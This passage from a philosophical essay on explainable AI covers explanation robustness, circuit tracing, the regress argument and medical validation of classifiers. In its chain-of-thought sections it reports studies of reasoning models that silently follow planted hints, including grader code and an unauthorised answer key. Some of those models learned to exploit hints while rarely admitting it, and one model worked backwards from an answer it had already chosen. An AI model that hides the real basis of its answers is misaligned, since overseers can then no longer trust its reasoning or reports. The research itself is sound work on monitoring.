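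d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Under explanatory robustness, methods with the same goal should give similar explanations of the same case, and different explanations when one method is applied to a very different case from the other. The tolerances ε, δ, ε′ and δ′ depend on the context. Schuster and Boge also allow exceptions, since two different cases may sometimes warrant the same explanation.

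The patient in the invented flu model has a sneeze, a headache and no fatigue. LIME gave sneezing 0.40 because it weighted the effect of sneezing with a headache (0.50) twice as heavily as the effect without one (0.20). Shapley values weight the two equally and give 0.35, if we remove facts the same way as before.

| | Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
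| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The methods agree if the doctor can tolerate differences of 0.1, but if she can tolerate only 0.01, they disagree even though nobody has made a mistake.

Under the looser tolerance, LIME and Shapley values meet both criteria in the following cases. A second patient has a headache and no fatigue but is not sneezing, and the model gives this patient only a 0.15 probability of flu. Both methods now give the headache 0.10 instead of 0.30 or 0.25, so their explanations reflect the difference between the patients. If the records also contain eye colour, which the model ignores, two patients who differ only in eye colour will get the same explanation from either method.

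But both explanations of the first patient's diagnosis leave out that sneezing and a headache reinforce each other. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness and offer the criteria as necessary conditions.

Even that may be too strict. A mole classifier might rely on the ruler when a photograph includes one and on the mole's border otherwise. If a slight crop removes the ruler, the label may stay the same while the reason for it changes completely. A faithful method would then give very different explanations for two almost identical cases. If a consistency test fails, engineers know that something is unstable, but they still have to find out whether it is the method or the network.

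Popular methods fail these tests. The saliency maps that looked alike for trained and random networks failed the requirement that different models get different explanations. Schuster and Boge also cite a comparison in which no method fully met the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations, although gradient-based methods did better than those that treat the model as a black box.

### Reasons that language models write

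A language model can produce its own explanation. Reasoning models, the kind most people now use for hard questions, write out a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem before the answer. A doctor who describes the mole to such a model can read this text and see whether it mentions the irregular border. But the model generates the chain of thought in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it accurately records how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like such a record.

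In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' explanations match what they do. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint and relied on it.

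There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user suggests an answer and asks for the model's opinion. In another, the model appears to have given that answer earlier in the conversation. A third puts a black square next to the correct option in ten worked examples and next to the hinted option in the real question. The others place the answer in data attached to the question, in a piece of grading code, or in a message telling the model it has gained unauthorised access to a system.

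*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When Anthropic's researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded them for exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

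Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the cases analysed, and the chain of thought acknowledged it in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of the variation. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

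| Hint | How often the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The hints people would most often encounter in ordinary use are at the top of the table. A doctor gives a model this kind of hint when she tells it her suspected diagnosis of a mole.

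Readers of the final answer alone learn even less. In a rough keyword count in *Lie to Me*, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them the hint appeared only in the chain of thought, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither place.

These percentages are much less exact than they look, because another language model usually has to judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. Young judged the same texts in two ways, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one and 98.9% with the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

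In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated Anthropic's experiment on thirty models and found more evidence that the result depends on the judge. People designed the tests, and an automated system ran them. DeepSeek-R1 again looked far more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to Anthropic's when the judge was Claude 3 Opus, a model from about the time of the original study. Nobody has a set of correct verdicts that would show which judge is right.

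Anthropic had written in reports on its recent models that tests of this kind no longer worked, because the models hardly used the hints. In its replication, Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still followed the hints, though less often than the older models did, and less often when the hint was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. But OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of its models' reasoning, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so the summary may have left out some mentions.

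All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap is partly an artifact, because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without help. When Redwood removed those questions, the gap fell to 19 points. A model with a correct hint can also build a sound argument for the answer without needing to mention the hint. Such an argument could be a good reason to believe the answer, even if it poorly describes how the model reached it.

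### When the written steps matter

Tests that add hints to multiple-choice questions may show language models' explanations at their least accurate, since a model can pick a letter without writing anything. An experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, described in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), supports this suspicion. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote anything predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

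On harder problems, a model may need to write out its reasoning, as a person needs paper for long division. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well, but that models also often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found important factors missing from the chains of thought of models with up to 31 billion parameters, even when the models needed to write out their reasoning. Models may also come to need written reasoning less. Jakub Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps.

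A chain of thought can reflect what the model did and still fail to help its readers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. They suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is some evidence that the written step corresponds to something that affects the answer.

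They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses, giving it the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution. The jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a flaw that could not exist, because the functions that measured the text and those that copied it stopped at the same character. Human experts rejected that analysis. Two of them, given the same material as the jury, agreed with each other only moderately.

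### Tracing the computation itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour, to avoid relying on the model's own text or on altered inputs alone. The best-known recent method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* and applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million "features". Many features respond to something people recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They cut the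 graph down to its most important parts and group features with related meanings.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph suggested that the model did something closer to reasoning than to recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

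This is again a surrogate model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features active, but the model no longer answered with a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

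The experiments also showed the model planning ahead. When asked for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before writing any of the line. Suppressing these features at that point changed how the line ended.

Another case connects this work to the experiments with hints. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, wrote that Claude settled on the number a calculation should end with and then worked out steps that led there. Researchers could see that Claude had worked backwards from the answer, which nobody could have established from the text of its chain of thought. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude can describe and reason with only a small set of its internal representations,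 which sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If that is right, even a model that reported everything it could would leave out most of its processing.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from circuit tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what was going on. The method borrows the original network's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them. It also adds "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the replacement model and the original. In Goodfire's replication, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement model reached 59% accuracy on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model predicts.

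Some behaviour may have no compact mechanism. Li and colleagues used seven kinds of analysis to study how a hint from an authority changes a model's answers, and none isolated a compact mechanism. They note that this does not prove that no such mechanism exists.

### Circuits that miss the mistakes

Researchers also look for circuits, small parts of a network that perform a particular task. To test a circuit, they leave it running and replace the activity in the rest of the network, for instance with averages. If the network still behaves the same way, they call the circuit faithful.

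Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a serious gap in this test. They used a standard task for GPT-2 small, an early language model. A prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Four circuits for this task agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. The test allowed only the two names as answers, so the circuits mostly gave the right answer when GPT-2 gave the wrong one.

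An explanation can score well on a conventional measure and still fail to reproduce most of a model's mistakes, because the mistakes are too rare to affect the score much. GPT-2 made only 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 prompts for the task. The circuit that researchers had worked out by hand scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the model's average performance, but it reproduced only 15.2% of those mistakes.

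Zhang and colleagues then searched for components the circuit had left out. Adding 63 of them raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and reduced its agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point, so at least some of the causes of the errors could be found. One circuit showed no such gap on a task about completing documentation for computer code, where it reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. On other tasks, part of the gap disappears when the comparison includes only close calls, which are harder for a circuit to match whether the model gets them right or wrong.

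This matters more to the doctor than any average does, because she wants to know whether the classifier has mislabeled this mole. An explanation that accounts for nearly all of the classifier's successes but few of its failures would give her a clear and mostly accurate picture of how it works, but would be little help when the classifier is wrong, which is when she needs it.

The reliability of a faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the missing activity. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and counts how often the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well gets the better score. On a task about completing spans of years, this happened in 4.4% of comparisons when the replacement activity came from other prompts, and in 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, when the activity was set to zero.

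### Faithful about which changes?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a particular model, set of changes and tolerance. An explanation is faithful if its numbers predict the effects of those changes within that tolerance. The changes must also be of a kind that the developers trained the model on or otherwise prepared it for. Greying out patches of a mole would therefore not count for a classifier developed using only whole photographs. Much of the confusion about faithfulness comes from treating it as something an explanation has or lacks regardless of these conditions.

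The flu model shows what difference this makes. Removing the headache from the patient's record lowers the probability of flu by 0.40. LIME predicts a fall of 0.30 and Shapley values predict 0.25, so LIME is closer. Removing both symptoms lowers the probability by 0.60, which Shapley values predict exactly, while LIME predicts 0.70. Neither method is more faithful in both cases, so the doctor should prefer LIME here for a question about a single symptom and Shapley values for a question about both together.

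The same is true of the circuits in GPT-2, which describe its successes well but most of its errors badly, and of the graph about Dallas, which correctly predicted what would happen when researchers swapped one state for another. Results from one model are weak evidence about another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even tests with a known correct answer depend on the task and its design, and that methods that improve faithfulness by one measure may not improve it by another.

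A manufacturer who tells a doctor that a classifier labeled a mole "malignant" because of its irregular border should be able to say how it checked this. It could smooth the borders in realistic photographs of moles, leave everything else alone and count how often the label changed as the explanation implies it should. It should include photographs that the classifier got wrong, and repeat the test whenever it retrains the network.

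## Why might transparency fall short of justifying belief?

Suppose the manufacturer sends the doctor a heatmap that marks the border of the mole in red, and tells her that the classifier labelled the mole malignant because of its border. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that she has no better reason to believe this explanation than she had to believe the label.

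### The regress

To make a black box, A, transparent, engineers build a second algorithm, P, a surrogate model whose procedures describe how variables inside A lead to its results. If A diagnoses skin cancer, these procedures would connect the size, shape and colour of a mole to labels such as "melanoma". A defender of transparency looks at the heatmap or decision tree that P produces and concludes that it shows how A works.

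But the defender has only seen what P produced. P may have grouped cases in a biased way or left out a variable that A depends on, and its output would look just as convincing. Durán and Jongsma conclude that P must itself be shown to be transparent before anyone can use it to justify a belief about A.

Durán and Pozzi describe a longer chain, in which one predictor, IP₁, explains the algorithm, a second, IP₂, explains IP₁, and so on. They add that the faults may be deliberate. Northpointe, which makes the COMPAS risk scores used in American courts, could offer explanations that suit its own interests, and so could a bank.

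They see two ways to end the chain. People can continue until they reach a predictor IPₙ that humans can survey, contest and audit, but a long chain of predictors would be useless in practice. Or they can accept one of the predictors on faith, but then they have no reason to think it reliable. Even a chain that ends in an auditable predictor has to preserve justification at every step from IPₙ back to IP₁.

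Suppose, as an invented example, that a chain has three links, each correct about the link below it in 95% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are correct in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. With ten links, the figure is about 60%. If the errors are not independent, all three links could be correct in as many as 95% of cases, if they always failed on the same ones, or as few as 85%, if no two ever failed on the same case.

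So a short chain of good links loses some support but not all of it. The regress is a bigger problem when nobody knows the percentages, because then the doctor can't tell how much to trust even one link.

### Does the explainer need an explainer?

Suppose P is a decision tree with five branches that tests whether the mole is wider than 6 mm, whether its border is irregular, and so on. The doctor can follow every branch and knows all the elements of the tree, so by Humphreys's definition it is not opaque to her, and she does not need IP₂.

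She still does not know whether the tree matches A, but that is a question about fidelity, not opacity. The faults that Durán and Jongsma warn about, biased groupings and missing variables, are failures to match A. The program that built the tree is probably too complicated for her to follow, but that doesn't matter if she can check the tree directly. Similarly, we can check a friend's solution to an equation by substituting it, however the friend arrived at it.

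Mishra (2021) makes a related objection in *Transparent AI*, a reply in the same journal issue. The usual account in machine learning is that opacity comes from a mismatch between calculations in very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. If so, it is unclear why a readable predictor could not overcome opacity. Mishra thinks Durán and Jongsma conflate different types of opacity and so undervalue some of the methods they criticise.

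Engineers can measure fidelity without knowing which moles are malignant. They give the tree and the classifier 1,000 new photographs and count how often the two agree. If the two agree on 950, the estimated fidelity is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

This measurement could still mislead the doctor. If the classifier is wrong about 50 of the photographs, they may be the same 50 on which the tree disagrees with it, as happened with most of the mistakes in the GPT-2 circuits. The tree would then have 95% fidelity but reproduce none of the classifier's errors. The tree and the classifier may also give the same label for different reasons, so the engineers have to alter the photographs and compare the effects. These problems call for better tests of the tree, and a second explainer would not solve them.

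An interpretable model avoids the regress. If the clinic labels moles with the five-branch tree itself, as Rudin would recommend, there is no separate P to worry about. Durán and Jongsma respond that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. They may be right about photographs, but their objection concerns how much accuracy the clinic would lose and doesn't depend on the regress.

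The regress is most troubling when A and P are the same system. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes a language model's explanations of its own answers as "outputs like any other". The user can read the explanation, but the process that produced it is as opaque as the one that produced the answer. Researchers can still test whether the explanation matches the process behind the answer, as they did in the experiments with hints, but a user who has only the text cannot.

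### If we can test the explainer, why not just test the classifier?

Measuring fidelity stops the regress, but it looks like a concession to reliabilism. The engineers justified their belief in the tree by comparing its outputs with the classifier's, without looking inside either. A reliabilist can ask why a good record justifies belief in the tree but not in the classifier. If it justifies both, the doctor could skip the tree and look up how often the classifier is right.

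Defenders of transparency must concede that evidence from outside an algorithm can justify a belief about it. But the two records support different beliefs. The doctor can learn from the classifier's record how often its labels are right. The tree's record gives her reason to believe that this particular label depended on, say, the width of the mole, and she can compare that with what she knows about the patient. Such a comparison exposed the asthma rule as a mistake, even though the predictions based on it matched the data.

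The concession is also less damaging than it seems, because Durán's own definition of justification by transparency already allows for it. The definition does not require a person's reasons for accepting an account of the output to come from inside the algorithm, so a measured fidelity of 95% could be one of those reasons.

Durán and Jongsma also make a concession when they suggest counting transparency as a reliability indicator, meaning evidence that an algorithm is reliable. They call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The weaker suggestion, that transparency is one indicator among several, fits the rest of their article better. But if P can provide any evidence about A's reliability, the regress argument cannot establish that P provides no reason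 to believe anything about A. Ferrario and Loi (2022) also ask whether explanation methods can serve as reliability indicators.

In *Response to our reviewers*, a later reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma (2021) write that reliabilism does not inherit "the algorithm regress". They are right, since nobody needs a second algorithm to count a classifier's errors. But a pathologist has to decide which moles in the test set were malignant, and a sceptic can ask why we should believe the pathologist. Every justification faces such questions. People usually stop asking them when they reach a method that has earned their confidence, and a defender of transparency can do the same.

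In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that even reliabilists need some knowledge of how a system is built. Their example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could believe that a contaminated laboratory is safe. They want developers to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers foresee. Without it, the certifiers would not know which errors to test for, though it is far less than an account of how the robot produced each reading.

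### Seeing how a label came about

As the asthma rule showed, a doctor can know exactly how a system reached its output even when that output is wrong. Durán and Pozzi imagine an algorithm that classifies a mole as melanoma because the mole is wider than 6 mm and asymmetrical. They say that knowing the algorithm's reasons does not guarantee that we understand why the mole falls into that category, or that the classification is correct.

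Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 moles are malignant, and that the rule flags 15 of them along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 15 of the 113 flagged moles, or 13%, are malignant. A doctor who reads the rule knows exactly why it flagged her patient's mole, but she can't work out that percentage from the rule. She needs to know what happened to other patients whose moles met the same conditions.

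The rule is still informative. A doctor already has evidence about the width and symmetry of melanomas, and she can use it once she sees that the algorithm relies on these features. Her justification then comes partly from seeing the rule and partly from that medical evidence.

Durán makes the stronger objection that justifying an output by the functions that computed it is circular. For example, the functions of a network that sorts faces into criminals and non-criminals explain its high score on test photographs, but they give no reason to believe that a person is a criminal. The objection holds against someone who cites only the functions, but not as a general rule, because the steps of a proof both lead to the conclusion and justify it, provided that each step is valid. In a footnote, Durán allows a defender of explanations to reply that explanations could show whether the network uses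 features that matter according to expert knowledge; with faces, that comparison would count against the network.

Transparency can also fall short because someone who has every number in a neural network may not understand its output. Páez explains why in *Axe the X in XAI*. In a linear system, each input has its own effect, but in a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. This dependence is repeated through many layers, so there is no sequence of decisions to follow.

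Páez also claims that nobody can verify that an explanation of a network's output is true, partly because many different parameter settings would predict equally well. This argument is less convincing, because although the training data are compatible with many networks, the manufacturer has a file with the parameters of the one it built. Páez proposes judging understanding by whether people can use the system successfully. By that standard, a surrogate only has to be true enough for the purpose.

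How much the gap in understanding matters depends on what the person wants. Durán and Pozzi hold that we must demonstrate a comprehensive understanding of a transparent algorithm for it to count as reliable. That requirement seems too strict for the doctor, who only wants to know whether the mole is malignant.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, describe an extreme case in which an algorithm decides between two answers by flipping a coin. A user can understand it completely and still have no idea which answer is right. They call such a user epistemically dependent on the system, because she has no easy way to check its outputs independently. But she has still learned something important, since she might have believed the answer if she had not known about the coin.

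### From the model to the world

Scientists often want more from an explanation than the doctor does. If a network recognises melanoma better than people can, a biologist may hope to learn from it how melanoma works. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this, however good both become. They write the chain as

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the true function relating inputs to outcomes in nature, such as patients' features to their diseases. The trained model h* approximates f. An explanation method E takes h* and produces an explanation g* = E(h*), which approximates h*.

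Researchers can test each arrow. They test whether h* is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and whether g* is faithful by comparing it with h*. But the biologist wants to know the structure of f, meaning the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes. Neither test compares the model's structure with that of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin support this with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with reality more than in the one before.

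In a 2021 experiment, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful, but they highlighted markers in the same way as lung tissue, so people could tell which was irrelevant only because they knew what radiologists look for.

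Testing a model at new hospitals would not expose a false clue that is present everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for an X-ray could be such a clue, since it had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a model that detects positioning makes the same predictions, and gets the same scores, as one that detects disease in the lungs. Testing at another hospital would expose the false clue only if that pattern did not hold there.

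A single sick patient X-rayed in the position used for healthy patients would settle the question, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. To do either, they must already know something about the disease or about how hospitals take X-rays.

The last case is a model that uses no false clues and is right about every possible input. Even this model may work quite differently from the phenomenon it predicts. For example, a bricklayer might lay one brick on the first day, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. One program predicts the total by adding up the bricks laid each day. Another multiplies the number of days by that number plus one and halves the result. Both are always right, and both can be explained faithfully. But only the explanation of the first program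 also describes how the total grows on the building site, as each day's bricks are added to the earlier ones.

A scientist might, by luck, have the model whose structure matches nature. Her belief about nature would then be true, but Oh and Jin say that her tests do not justify it, because the other model would have given the same results.

As a general principle, this argument would rule out too much. A classifier has the same good record whether it is right or wrong about a particular mole, yet Oh and Jin accept that a good record can justify believing a prediction. A better argument is that perfect predictions do not by themselves make it likely that the model works as nature does, whereas a 95% record does make it likely that a label is correct.

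Testing a model's predictions can still help show whether its structure matches that of the disease, up to a point. Suppose a scientist has ten equally plausible models, and only one works the way the disease does. If tests at new hospitals rule out six of the wrong models, the chance that any given remaining model is the right one rises from one in ten to one in four. But if those four make the same prediction for every patient, further tests of their predictions can't raise that chance.

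One reply is that researchers could use causal knowledge to allow only models whose parts are connected as they are in nature, so that a faithful explanation of the model would also describe nature. Oh and Jin agree, but say that the researchers put that structure there themselves and did not learn it from the model. The model may also carry out each permitted step by a method unlike nature's, so the same problem returns at a finer level of detail.

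They do accept that explanations are useful in science, because an explanation can suggest, though not establish, how a phenomenon works. If a faithful heatmap kept highlighting a ring of dots that dermatologists had never paid attention to, a biologist could investigate whether the dots are related to cancer. Even to count as a serious hypothesis, the finding would have to fit with existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems, or be testable by experiment.

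None of this gives the doctor a reason to distrust the classifier. Oh and Jin accept that someone can be justified in believing a prediction without being able to explain why it is right. They object to treating an explanation of a model as a discovery about the world, and they observe that careful scientists already look for further evidence before publishing such a claim.

### Reasons to stop believing

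Defenders of transparency can accept much of this and reply that looking inside a system is valuable mainly because it can show people when not to believe the system. Philosophers call such information a defeater. McGrath explains in *Undercutting Defeat* that when a defeater removes a person's justification, the original ground remains but no longer justifies the belief. A defeater can also weaken a justification without removing it.

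The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the belief. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a network that labels a video "cat". If another program detects barking, that rebuts the label. If a saliency map shows that the network relied mostly on the grass, that undercuts the label, although there may still be a cat in the video.

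They borrow a formal version from Matthew Kotzen. The degree to which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, is

dc(E, H, K) = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

An undercutting defeater is information that lowers this number when we add it to K.

Suppose that in the manufacturer's tests the classifier labelled 95% of malignant moles and 5% of harmless ones "malignant". The ratio in the formula is then 19. If one in five of the moles the doctor photographs is malignant, the label raises the probability for this mole from 20% to 83%. Then a heatmap shows that the classifier relied on the ruler, which appears in all of the clinic's photographs but was rare in the tests. The engineers find that when a ruler is in the picture, the classifier labels 95% of malignant moles and 76% of harmless ones "malignant". The ratio falls to 1.25 and the probability to 24%.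 The doctor has learned that the label is very weak evidence of malignancy, not that the mole is harmless.

Transparency should be better at giving reasons to doubt an output than at justifying belief in it. A doctor who inspects the steps behind an output has reason to doubt it if she finds one important step that is unsound, but she can justify believing it this way only if she knows that all the important steps are sound.

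But many defeaters are unrelated to transparency. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, believing it was a military aircraft. The schedule of commercial flights could have corrected this belief, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that a better understanding of the ship's identification system would not have provided this information. A defeater also has to be noticed to be useful. The crew had data showing that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack, but it was on a screen too far away.

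An explanation can also lead a doctor to doubt a correct label. If the heatmap wrongly indicates that the model relied on the ruler, the doctor may dismiss a real melanoma. So the heatmap's fidelity to the model still matters, although a doubtful heatmap can justify ordering a biopsy even when it would not justify skipping one.

However, defeaters and justification are hard to separate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 1,000 moles and gets 950 right, and a doctor looks at the explanation for each label.

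| Explanation | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| Looks sensible | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

The suspicious explanations are defeaters. But if they appear this much more often with wrong labels, a sensible explanation raises the chance that the label is right from 95% to 97.7%. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a similar idea, that systems could tell users when a search for defeaters has found none. Transparency would then provide some justification, but how much depends on how often sensible explanations accompany wrong labels. Finding that out requires comparing the explanations with the true diagnoses.

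## Is high accuracy enough?

If the doctor needs a set of true diagnoses to find out how good an explanation is, she could skip the explanation and check how often the classifier's labels match those diagnoses. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London defended roughly this attitude for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise patients' moods without being sure why it helps. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because they knew what happened to patients who took them.

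London thinks explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This theory was plausible, but clinical trials showed it was false. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease than engineers know about the forces on a bridge, so in medicine a good test is often better evidence than a good theory. London therefore sees no reason to prefer readable programs in medicine when less readable ones are more accurate.

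In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that hospitals should trust thorough validation of AI systems rather than explanations of single outputs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghassemi's group accepted that explanations can help people study a system in general. But a doctor who sees an explanation of one output often cannot tell whether it is sensible, and falls back on intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises a talk in which Ghassemi said that doctors need to know when a system is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from a different population.

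Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with single outputs mostly concerns images. When a heatmap marks part of a photograph, the doctor cannot know whether the network responded to the same thing she sees there. But if a program that reads health records picks out a patient's glucose level, she knows what that is and can judge whether it matters. Their reply is fair, but in making it they concede the point about the mole classifier.

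### What a clinical trial tests

The comparison with drugs supports accuracy scores less than it seems to. In a randomised trial, researchers give a treatment to patients chosen by chance and measure whether they do better than the others. A classifier that scores 95% on stored photographs might still not help patients. The doctor might ignore its labels, or might have spotted the same melanomas herself. The classifier might also send many healthy people for unnecessary biopsies. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats good prediction and benefit to patients as different properties, and recommends that evidence of one should prompt tests for the other.

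London would not disagree, since he wanted hospitals to compare AI systems with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and to use each system only for tasks for which it had passed such a trial. In his view, the pneumonia model was right about asthmatics' risk under usual care, but nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home. His argument therefore supports trusting a system that has done well in a trial, but not yet the mole classifier, which so far has only a test score.

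Cinà and colleagues point out that trials of AI are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary clinics, and go out of date. They suggest using explanations to weed out implausible models before a trial begins, and see no need to choose between explaining a model and testing it. They also doubt that AI should be compared to drugs, and point to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to know enough about the machine to control the ways it can fail.

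### Sorting faces into criminals and non-criminals

A high score can also come from a test that measures the wrong thing. Durán's main example is a paper in which Wu and Zhang (2016) trained programs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces alone. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* reprints the paper with a reply to critics.

The researchers collected ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photos of non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 photos of criminals, 330 came from police notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest. They cropped each photo to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale, evened out the brightness and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels.

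They tried four kinds of program, and a neural network did best. To test it, they divided the photos into ten parts, trained it on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The network labelled 89.51% of the photos correctly. Its AUC, the measure that Caruana and colleagues used for their pneumonia model, was 0.9540.

The second figure, the AUC, measures how often a criminal gets a higher score than a non-criminal, here 95.4% of the time. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but accuracy also depends on the cut-off someone chooses for turning scores into labels. Suppose a classifier gives two harmless moles scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and two malignant ones 0.3 and 0.4. Its AUC is 1, the maximum, because both malignant moles score higher than both harmless ones. But with a cut-off of 0.5 it labels all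 four harmless, so its accuracy is 50% and it misses both cancers.

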